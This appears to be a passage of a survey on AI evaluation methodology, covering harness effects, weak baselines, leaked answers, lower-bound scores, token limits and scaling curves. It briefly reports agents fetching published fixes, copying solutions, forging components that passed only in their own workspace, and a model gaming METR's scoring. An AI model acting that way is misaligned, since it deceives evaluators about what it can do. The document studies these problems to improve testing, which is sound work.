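With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its fix as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of these patches could not be applied to the code. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and a program generated the patch. The score rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three runs. (*What Does a Harness Buy?* quotes 19.1% and 73.4%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.) Among the patches that could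 be applied, about 62% fixed the bug with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gain therefore seems to come from the change in how the model submitted its fixes.

Missing instructions can create a similar gap. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested four models on simulated office work, running each in OpenClaw and in a second harness, usually one made by the model's developer. OpenClaw initially scored 2 to 29 points lower, but the two harnesses scored within 6 points of each other once both supplied the same detailed instructions. Time limits can also distort a baseline. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found 58 runs that had saved output files before hitting the time limit. It scored those files separately because a run could receive a zero even if the work was finished.

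Some faults are much smaller but still matter in a close comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. In two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, the version of Node (which runs JavaScript programs) differed from the grader's. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the harness's version and the grader then crashed, so the run counted as a failure.

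Thirteen failures in 5,778 runs barely affect the overall average, but all of them occurred in two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. The model Kimi K3 lost five runs in Pi and two in OpenCode. Its scores in the two harnesses differed by 1.7 points, a statistically significant gap. If all seven lost runs had succeeded, the gap would have been 1.2 points.

Baselines that are too low can also exaggerate gains from training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most reported scores for the models before this training that were well below the developer's official figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly. Better prompts, the recommended temperature and a program that read the answers correctly could have produced the same improvement without the training.

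### Leaked answers and hints

A leaked answer raises both scores if both set-ups can reach it, but if only the new set-up can, the leak looks like an elicitation gain. This can easily happen when a harness adds web access, because many coding benchmarks use bugs from public projects whose fixes are online. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had supposedly solved. With the source blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

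The answer may also be in the files that the agent receives. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their tasks came with the project's later history, including the fix. When they removed this history, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points. Some agents in Dan and colleagues' tests forged software components that they couldn't download. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's workspace but failed in a clean copy.

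Blocking network access doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to such contamination. Some studies in that field had reported gains even from random or incorrect rewards.

Hints about particular tasks are harder to spot. One instruction in the original SWE-Bench Pro named the function and the block of code to change. A harness can also contain hints if its designer has seen the test tasks. Zheng and colleagues included a harness that a search program had tuned on the same 350 bugs used to test it. It scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than its starting version, but they caution that the comparison was not fair.

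### Checking a claimed jump

Four checks deal with most of these problems:

1. **Held-out tasks.** Test both versions on tasks that nobody used in designing or choosing them, with no access to published answers. This also guards against overfitting by automatic search. In *Self-Harness*, the gains on held-out tasks ranged from 1.5 to 21.4 points across seven combinations of model and benchmark.
2. **Reruns.** Run both versions several times with nothing changed, and use fresh runs for whichever version won the search.
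3. **A tuned baseline.** Give the old version its recommended settings, equally clear instructions and the same effort at improvement. Score both versions with a method that accepts right answers in any reasonable form, and read some of the failures.
4. **Equal cost.** Allow both versions the same number of attempts and a similar amount of text or money. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the reasons that many reported gains from training are unproven.

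The number of attempts matters because extra attempts can account for most of a gain. When PaLM's answers to school arithmetic problems were chosen by a vote among 40 attempts, it did nearly as well with the prompt "Let's think step by step" as with worked examples. Comparing worked examples with a vote to the "step by step" prompt without one would therefore credit the examples with a gain that came mostly from the vote.

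A gain that disappears when the baseline is repaired can still provide evidence of the model's ability. GLM 5.1 scored 19.3% on *Claw-SWE-Bench* with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full adapter. The model could already fix about 71% of the bugs, but the minimal adapter hid most of that ability. The 71.2% score is therefore better evidence of what the model can do, though the increase is poor evidence that the full adapter made it a better programmer.

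Dan and colleagues uncovered hidden ability by repairing the tasks. One task was to list the applications on a computer. The instruction led agents to write "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No earlier configuration had passed, but all five systems in the comparison did once the instruction said to leave out ".app". A repair like this could also give away too much of the solution. The team wanted to check that each new instruction was sufficient without rewriting it around the reference solution, so they had a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone. This engineer had seen neither the reference solution nor the original task.

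## Whether a capability belongs to the model or the system

When a better adapter lets GLM 5.1 submit its fixes properly, the credit for fixing the bugs still goes to the model. The credit is harder to assign when a harness looks things up, does the arithmetic or contains rules that someone else worked out. There are three main positions on such cases:

- A capability belongs to the weights, and a harness only reveals it.
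- A capability belongs to the whole system, just as a person with a calculator can multiply numbers that the person alone could not.
- A claim that a model "can" do something is incomplete until it states the conditions.

The distinction between model and system matters in practice. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what anyone could later get the model to do, while someone buying a finished product only needs to know what the product does.

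### What a fair test may supply

The best argument for crediting a capability to the model's weights comes from cognitive science, which separates competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know about gravity but can't control their hands well enough to show it.

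A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should also distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank's finding that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo faced such a demand when it had to fix bugs without opening the files.

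The analogy holds only if the test removes an obstacle and supplies nothing else. Unlike a puppet show, which doesn't teach the baby that objects fall, a harness often gives the model information, so success with it doesn't prove that the knowledge was in the weights.

### Abilities under stated conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. They define the model as its architecture and weights, and treat the sampling procedure, the scaffolding and even the tokenizer as background conditions. They therefore attribute the capability to the weights, as the first position does, but accept that what the model can show depends on those conditions.

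Testing such a claim requires choosing the questions and deciding what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on vases from another dynasty would be informative only if those vases were similar enough to Ming ones. Harding and Sharadin also value tests that resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. OpenAI's complaint about ARC Prize's harness was essentially that it didn't resemble those conditions.

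They treat what a user can do with a model separately. Even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it with the model's help. The person with the calculator is another example.

The positions are easier to compare in symbols. Let p(x, H) be the chance that a fixed model solves task x in harness H. The conditional claim that the model can do x in H then means

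p(x, H) ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen standard of reliability, such as 90%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold like this to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. Someone who credits the weights could say that a model can do x if any harness at all brings p(x, H) above δ. But a harness could simply print a stored answer, and then every model could do everything. The definition needs a limit on what the harness may contain, and much of the disagreement is about where to put it.

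### More reliable or newly able

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better harnesses let a model solve more tasks or only solve the same ones more often. They kept the weights fixed and compared pass@k before and after Claude Opus 5 rewrote the harnesses. Researchers had made similar pass@k comparisons in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

Three of the datasets are static, meaning that the model answers each question without taking any action first. In LawBench, it reads about a legal case and names the criminal charges. The starting harness puts labelled examples in the prompt, and the optimised one picks out relevant information from the same pool of examples. The table compares OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B model with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

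| Dataset and attempts | 20B, starting harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, starting harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, 1 attempt | 18.86% | 44.00% | 27.95% |
| LawBench, 64 attempts | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions), 1 attempt | 6.25% | 9.64% | 16.94% |
| USPTO, 64 attempts | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| Symptom2Disease (diagnosis), 1 attempt | 82.08% | 84.66% | 85.08% |
| Symptom2Disease, 64 attempts | 95.75% | 94.81% | 95.75% |

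On LawBench, the small model in the optimised harness led the large one by 16.05 points when each had one attempt per question. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64. A user who gets one answer per question would do better with the small model in that harness, but the large model can solve a few more of the questions when given many attempts.

Most of the small model's gain came from questions it could already solve occasionally. With the starting harness, it solved 53 of the 100 test questions at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of these, missed the other four and solved seven new ones. The 49 questions account for 21 of the 25 points it gained in single-attempt score. A split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur by chance more than half the time, so there is little sign that the model could solve a wider range of questions.

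Kim and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, and the starting harness drew new labelled examples for each attempt. The 53 questions are therefore the ones the model could solve with up to 64 different sets of examples, not with a single prompt. Some of the knowledge may have come from the examples, even before anyone improved the harness.

### When the model can look for more

The results were different on HotpotQA, where the model can search Wikipedia twice before it answers. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*, and the evidence was in an article about George Litto. With the old harness, the second search repeated the question and never reached the article in 128 attempts, and the output was that the producer was not mentioned. With the new harness, the second search used a name found in the first round. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the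 model answered correctly in 122. Both harnesses used the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same search program.

Let r be the chance that an attempt reaches the evidence, a the chance of a right answer with the evidence, and g the chance of a right answer without it. The chance of success is

p = r × a + (1 − r) × g.

If r is 0 and the answer is hard to guess, p is close to 0 and more attempts hardly help. A new harness that raises r to 98% makes the question solvable. In a static task, the model has the whole question from the start, so r is effectively 1 in every harness. A better harness can only raise a, and if a was already above 0, enough attempts with the old harness would have produced the answer. A harness for a static task can still add something if it brings in outside knowledge or a tool, but rearranging the same input usually won't.

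The new harness added something the system lacked, because the fact about the producer came from an article. But Qwen still had to read the article and recognise the answer, so the harness was only partly responsible for the success.

Interaction makes such additions possible but doesn't guarantee them. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness solved 82.5% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts. Two optimised harnesses raised this to between 88.9% and 92.1%, but the model also reached 92.1% with the starting harness and more reasoning.

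On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B's coverage rose only slightly, from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% with the old harness. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions. This raised the smaller model's single-attempt score from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost the same as the larger model's, but its coverage stayed at 73.2%.

### Harnesses written by stronger models

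A harness can also improve performance a lot on static tasks when it contains the solution. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A typical question asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. Each model writing a harness, called a builder, received 195 questions with answers and could include any code in the harness.

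GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on the four benchmarks without a harness. Its mean score across 57 harnesses was 76.3%, and it reached 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 created. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a harness.

In many cases, though, code or fixed rules answered the questions instead of GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues recorded how each answer was produced in some of the runs, and in the five best of these, between 78% and 100% of the answers came from code or rules. The harness at 100%, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, scored 87.9%. If the model contributed nothing to the answers, any other model would have given the same score. It would be odd to count this as a capability of GPT-5.4-mini's weights.

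Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harnesses mainly recover latent competence, because gains were largest where the model had the most room to improve. But fixed rules would produce the same pattern. A set of rules that answers 90% of questions correctly regardless of the model would add 41 points to a model that starts at 49% and 14 points to one that starts at 76%. GPT-5.5's harnesses in fact added about 37 points to GPT-5.4-mini and 14 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. Some of the gain may still be recovered latent competence, since every harness also made sure that a program could read the model's answers.

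Having the weak model write its own harness is a better test of what the strong builders contributed. The harnesses GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself added 19 points on average, while those GPT-5.5 wrote added 39. The difference varied by benchmark.

| Benchmark | No harness | Harness by GPT-5.4-mini | Harness by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 64.9% | 80.3% |
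| MMToM-QA | 41.2% | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9% | 47.4% | 85.7% |

On BigToM, whose questions follow a simple pattern, GPT-5.4-mini could work out the rules from the labelled examples almost as well as GPT-5.5. On MuMA-ToM, which involves several people's goals and beliefs about one another, GPT-5.4-mini's own harnesses added almost nothing, while GPT-5.5's added 39 points. GPT-5.5 evidently put something into its harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini couldn't work out.

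Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, similarly found that performance depends on which model builds the harness. Their system reads the logs of an agent's runs and rewrites its harness. When Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the harness for GPT-5 mini, the new harnesses beat human-designed ones in every area tested. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own, the new harnesses failed to beat the human-designed ones in most areas.

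But a strong builder doesn't always supply knowledge that the model lacks. In one data-science benchmark, agents often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on the data used to fit it. Hao and colleagues note that the language model was able to hold some data back for checking but didn't do so reliably. A rule in the prompt to hold data back is therefore a reminder, and it's fair to say the resulting gain reveals an ability the model already had.

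### Five harnesses or five runs

Hao and colleagues also compared five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The best agent fixed 147 bugs, and the five together fixed 184. Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was capable of fixing the other 37 but did not fix them with the best agent's harness.

That may be true, but as with the combined score on CORE-Bench, repeated runs of a single harness might have done about as well. Suppose that the best harness always fixes 108 of the bugs and fixes another 78 half the time. One run fixes 108 + 39 = 147 on average. Five runs together fix

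108 + 78 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 184,

exactly the number that the five different harnesses fixed. Two such runs would disagree on 39 bugs, or 13% of the 300. Liu and Han found the same rate of disagreement between repeated runs in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, though with newer models and on unusually hard tasks. The example shows that luck could explain the whole increase, not that it does.

The number of bugs that all five agents fixed is better evidence of real differences. It was only 52, while five runs of the imagined harness would agree on about 110. But the other four agents were weaker, fixing only 102 to 119 bugs each, which would lower the overlap anyway. Running each agent five times would show whether particular bugs consistently need a particular harness. The appendix describing the comparison doesn't report such reruns.

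### Three questions to ask about a gain

No single position fits all of these results. On LawBench, the harness mostly helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, which fits the view that a harness reveals capability already in the weights. The theory-of-mind harnesses performed much of the task, so their scores belong to the system. The conditional account can describe both cases, but only if the claim names the harness and the number of attempts.

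Whether a capability belongs to the model depends partly on who supplied the knowledge. Facts, rules and solution code from a person, a document or a stronger model are additions to the model, while instructions to use something it already knows are not. Reading the harness usually shows which it contains. Another check is to run the harness with a much weaker model. If the score barely changes, the original model wasn't contributing much.

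**Does the gain transfer to new tasks?** Kim and colleagues moved their text-classification harness to three new datasets and gave it labelled examples from each. Its coverage at 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the starting harness's, because one of its prompts allowed several answers at once. That suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but the harness used the same prompt for Banking77, where each bank customer's query has exactly one correct label. When a customer wrote about needing a new card and living in the United States, the system gave two labels and was marked wrong. The harness therefore contained some knowledge of particular datasets. Successful transfer would be weaker evidence that a gain belongs to the model, because a calculator also helps with new sums but is still an addition to the model.

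If the model succeeds without the harness when given many attempts (large k), the harness has probably made an existing ability more reliable. This test is unreliable when answers are easy to guess. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible diagnoses, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. That is as good as any result in the table at that number of attempts. Reading the model's reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics, helps rule out lucky answers.

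Repeated failure is also fairly weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 128 times in a row in about 28% of such tests (0.99¹²⁸), and after 128 failures, success rates of up to about 2.3% remain plausible. For the *Blow Out* question, the logs give another reason to think more attempts wouldn't have helped, because they show that the old harness kept repeating the question instead of searching for the name it needed.

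## Fixed-protocol scores as lower bounds

A success on a benchmark shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task under that protocol. An agent that fails to fix a bug, for example, may only have lacked a command, a clearer instruction or a few more minutes. People who test models for dangerous abilities therefore often treat a score as a lower bound on what the model could do in a better set-up.

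### When the bound holds

Let S(H) be a fixed model's true average success rate on a benchmark in harness H, and let S* be the highest rate it could reach in any harness that somebody could build within agreed limits, such as containing no stored answers. Then

S(H) ≤ S*

for every permitted harness. The difference is the latent capability that the test missed. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can try every harness.

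A tester can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by finding one protocol under which it succeeds, but showing that the model is incapable of it requires arguing that nobody will find a much better protocol.

Testers see only a measured score, which luck can push above S(H) and even above S*. At 95% confidence, one success in a single attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and one success in 20 attempts with any rate above about 0.3%. Leaked answers and cheating also inflate scores. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after marking as failures the runs in which the model had gamed the scoring. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes.

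A score can also depend on help that users won't have. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with automated feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. The higher score is a lower bound on performance only for users who can check the answers.

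Even a sound lower bound on benchmark performance may not apply to the work the benchmark represents. METR has found that agents usually do better on programming benchmarks than in messier real settings. Some agents could solve hour-long coding problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

### Low scores that later tests overturned

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer security tests, and concluded that language models did not yet do well on them. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran some of the same models in a harness called Naptime. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1 is perfect. Glazunov and Brand changed how the benchmark detects success in the memory corruption tests, and the table uses their version for both set-ups.

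| Tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, repaired | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Naptime's headline score for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests was 20 times the 0.05 that Meta had reported. When the model had 20 attempts in both set-ups, the gain was fivefold, still enough to overturn the original conclusion for this model and this kind of test. On the memory corruption tests, Naptime made little difference with one attempt and helped mainly when the model had many.

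The last row shows a lower bound that was too high. Some of the memory corruption problems had an easy solution their designers had not intended. Once Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Naptime hardly helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 on buffer overflow with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, both with 20 attempts. But the Naptime scores were lower bounds too. Adding one sentence that stated the goal explicitly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

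A similar reversal occurred on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the exercises it used, and the benchmark's creators had reported 40% for GPT-4. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reached 95% with simple, well-known methods. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the paper used newer models, allowed five attempts and left out 15 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available.

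Their own runs of GPT-4o allow a fairer comparison. In the baseline harness, it solved 26 of the 85 remaining tasks with one attempt each, and 43 with ten. In the improved harness, it solved 79 with five attempts each, 36 more than the baseline with half as many attempts. The 95% result, or 81 tasks, came from a version in which the stronger o1-preview did the planning.

Some of the answers may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks seemed easy. Leaked answers would also have helped the baseline, and nine tasks are too few to explain a gain of 36. A larger leak is still possible, because longer runs give a model more chances to recall an answer.

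### Limits on tokens and time

A test can also miss a capability by stopping too early. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular let recent models use far more tokens than usual on private security tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a determined user could easily afford one. Testing costs much more because it requires many tasks and several runs of each.

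Long tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the best models' time horizon on security tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A low limit can therefore understate the pace of progress as well as current capability.

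The effect varies greatly between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit above its usual level.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
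| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because McFadyen and colleagues started from the highest limits in common use. Some published TerminalBench results used limits equivalent to less than a million tokens, and AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on software tasks by about 25%. But HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the limit rose more than 600-fold.

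Time limits can make a slow harness look less capable than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the usual time on Terminal-Bench tasks, which closed most of the gap in scores between harnesses. The faster harness had mainly saved time, and the model could solve the tasks with either one.

### Attempts to measure the shortfall

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared weak elicitation, using a simple harness, with strong elicitation, based on the best public leaderboard results. It forecast that by January 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. For Cybench, a security benchmark, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

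The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified seems to have been much smaller. The public scores already given for Claude Opus 4 and for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, range only from 73.2% to 80.9%. This comparison is rough because even the worst harness on a leaderboard may be better than the simple one behind the forecast. But it suggests that scores from simple harnesses came to understate models' abilities on this benchmark by less.

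*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the models tested in published research on AI in medicine, law, education and other fields lagged behind the best available. It uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the first version of the study, the typical paper had tested a model 10.85 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.4 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In a September revision covering 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points.

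This gap comes from researchers using old models and weaker versions of current ones, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, so it isn't an elicitation gain. Any loss from poor prompts or missing tools would be additional. Gringras and Salahshoor attribute about a quarter of the gap to the time peer review takes.

The size of the gap also depends on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text could be analysed for this, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest, testing was assumed to have happened 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. Among the 746 papers in the revised analysis that give a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Either the assumed dates are often too late, which makes the gap look bigger, or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

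Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the loss from poor elicitation with a constructed example in which nine downgrades lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to about 10%. Only three of the downgrades come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The example shows how losses could multiply, but it doesn't measure how much poor elicitation lowers a fixed model's score.

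They also estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested, a finding more relevant to the lower-bound argument. If a paper reports that an old model failed at diagnosis without tools, and its abstract concludes that language models can't diagnose patients, the abstract treats a lower bound on one model's ability as an upper bound on the ability of all language models.

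### A test of METR's own harnesses

METR's time horizons would be too low if its harnesses were worse than the ones people use. In February 2026, METR checked this by comparing its default harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex. ReAct takes one action at a time. Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate several options before each action.

METR tested whether the differences could be due to chance by recalculating the horizons many times from random samples of its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's result barely changed when METR quadrupled the token budget to 32 million.

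METR had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of the two default scaffolds for its model. The comparison may still understate what the products can do. Their designers expect a person to check in on the work, but METR's tasks run unattended. METR thought extra prompting, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might also make better use of Codex than GPT-5 does.

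These results are compatible with Naptime's large gains, because CyberSecEval 2 asked for an answer in one reply and left no room for reasoning, while METR's harnesses already let a model reason, act and respond to what happens. The comparisons of coding harnesses also found small gaps, except where one harness lacked something the task required. Neither set of results rules out larger gains from a harness designed for a particular task.

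### Allowing for what a test missed

Evaluators try to reduce the shortfall and then leave a margin for whatever remains, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other harnesses, but both seemed to do worse. When it read the failed runs, it found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but this correction is biased upwards because METR looked for faults only among the failures.

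An outside tester may not know the best techniques. OpenAI therefore assured METR that it had shared any elicitation methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report.

The margin has to cover later improvements. Suppose that a model's measured horizon is h, that better techniques and further training could multiply it by at most g before the next test, and that T is a horizon the evaluators still consider safe. They then need

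h × g < T.

METR estimated the growth from OpenAI's past models. It simulated many plausible growth rates, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and took a value that only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to greatly accelerate AI research or survive independently of people, the two dangers it was assessing. The forecast assumed no break in the trend, so a sudden breakthrough could have eliminated the safety margin.

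A forecast like this also depends on how the evaluators measured the trend. If they tested every model with a small token limit, the trend could look too shallow, as in AISI's security tasks, and the margin would be too small. AISI now tests models at several limits and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving new tasks. Even at those limits, results may level off because of the harness rather than the model.

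The same problem affects any safety rule that applies once a model reaches a certain score. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A rule with a 20% threshold would apply to this model only if testers used the larger token limit. To be enforceable, such a rule has to specify how hard testers must try, for instance by requiring the tools and budget that a realistic attacker could have.

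Others can judge how hard testers tried only if the testers report their protocol. AISI wants them to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that also covers the exact model and whether its reasoning mode was on. Of the papers they could read in full that tested a model with such a mode, only about a fifth stated whether it was on.

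## What scaling curves miss

AISI's token limits changed both the individual scores and the slope of a trend across models. Scaling curves, which relate performance to training compute, also depend on how the models are tested, so each curve holds only for the protocol used to produce it.

### What a curve records

The most regular curves track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of ordinary text. A common form is

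L(C) = c / C^γ + h,

where C is training compute and c, γ and h are constants fitted to existing models. As compute grows, the loss falls smoothly towards h. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that curves of this kind have held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold.

Scores on particular tasks scale less predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

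Task scores depend on the harness as well as on training compute. A forecaster who has tested models in only one harness has no data on how they would score in another. A better harness can raise the whole scaling curve. It can also make the curve steeper, in which case future models trained with more compute will gain more from it than current models do.

### Two curves for the same models

In their chain-of-thought experiments, for example, Wei and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's LaMDA on MultiArith, a set of fairly easy multi-step arithmetic problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

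| LaMDA's size (billions of weights) | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 68 | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| 137 | 7.6% | 44.9% |

With direct answers, a model more than 300 times larger scores only 1.8 points higher. A forecaster who saw only this column would have expected a model ten times larger than the biggest LaMDA to score about 8%, and might have concluded that scale doesn't help with such problems. But the biggest LaMDA could already solve 45% of them when it wasn't limited to direct answers.

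The second column could have misled a forecaster too. Chain of thought lowered the scores of the three smallest models because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A researcher with access only to those models would probably have dropped the method.

A forecast based on Google's smaller PaLM models would have missed two separate gains in the largest one, the first from scale and the second from prompting. With direct answers, PaLM scored 4.2% at 8 billion weights and 7.3% at 62 billion. A straight line through these points, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 11% at 540 billion. The model actually scored 42.2% with the same prompt, 31 points above the forecast. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score another 52 points, to 94.7%.

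Suzgun and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2022 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the large public benchmark BIG-Bench. On some of the tasks, scores stayed flat with increasing model size when models answered directly, but rose when they wrote out their reasoning. The flat curves therefore showed only that larger models were no better at answering these tasks directly.

Wei and colleagues suggest from their results that chain of thought helps most when the task takes several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve for direct answers is fairly flat. A flat curve on a multi-step task is therefore poor evidence that scale has stopped helping, and may be a reason to try another prompt.

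### Whether abilities appear suddenly

PaLM's jump from 7.3% to 42.2% with an unchanged prompt is an example of what Wei, Tay and colleagues call an emergent ability, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. In another of their examples, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when tested on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights without the design change they had proposed.

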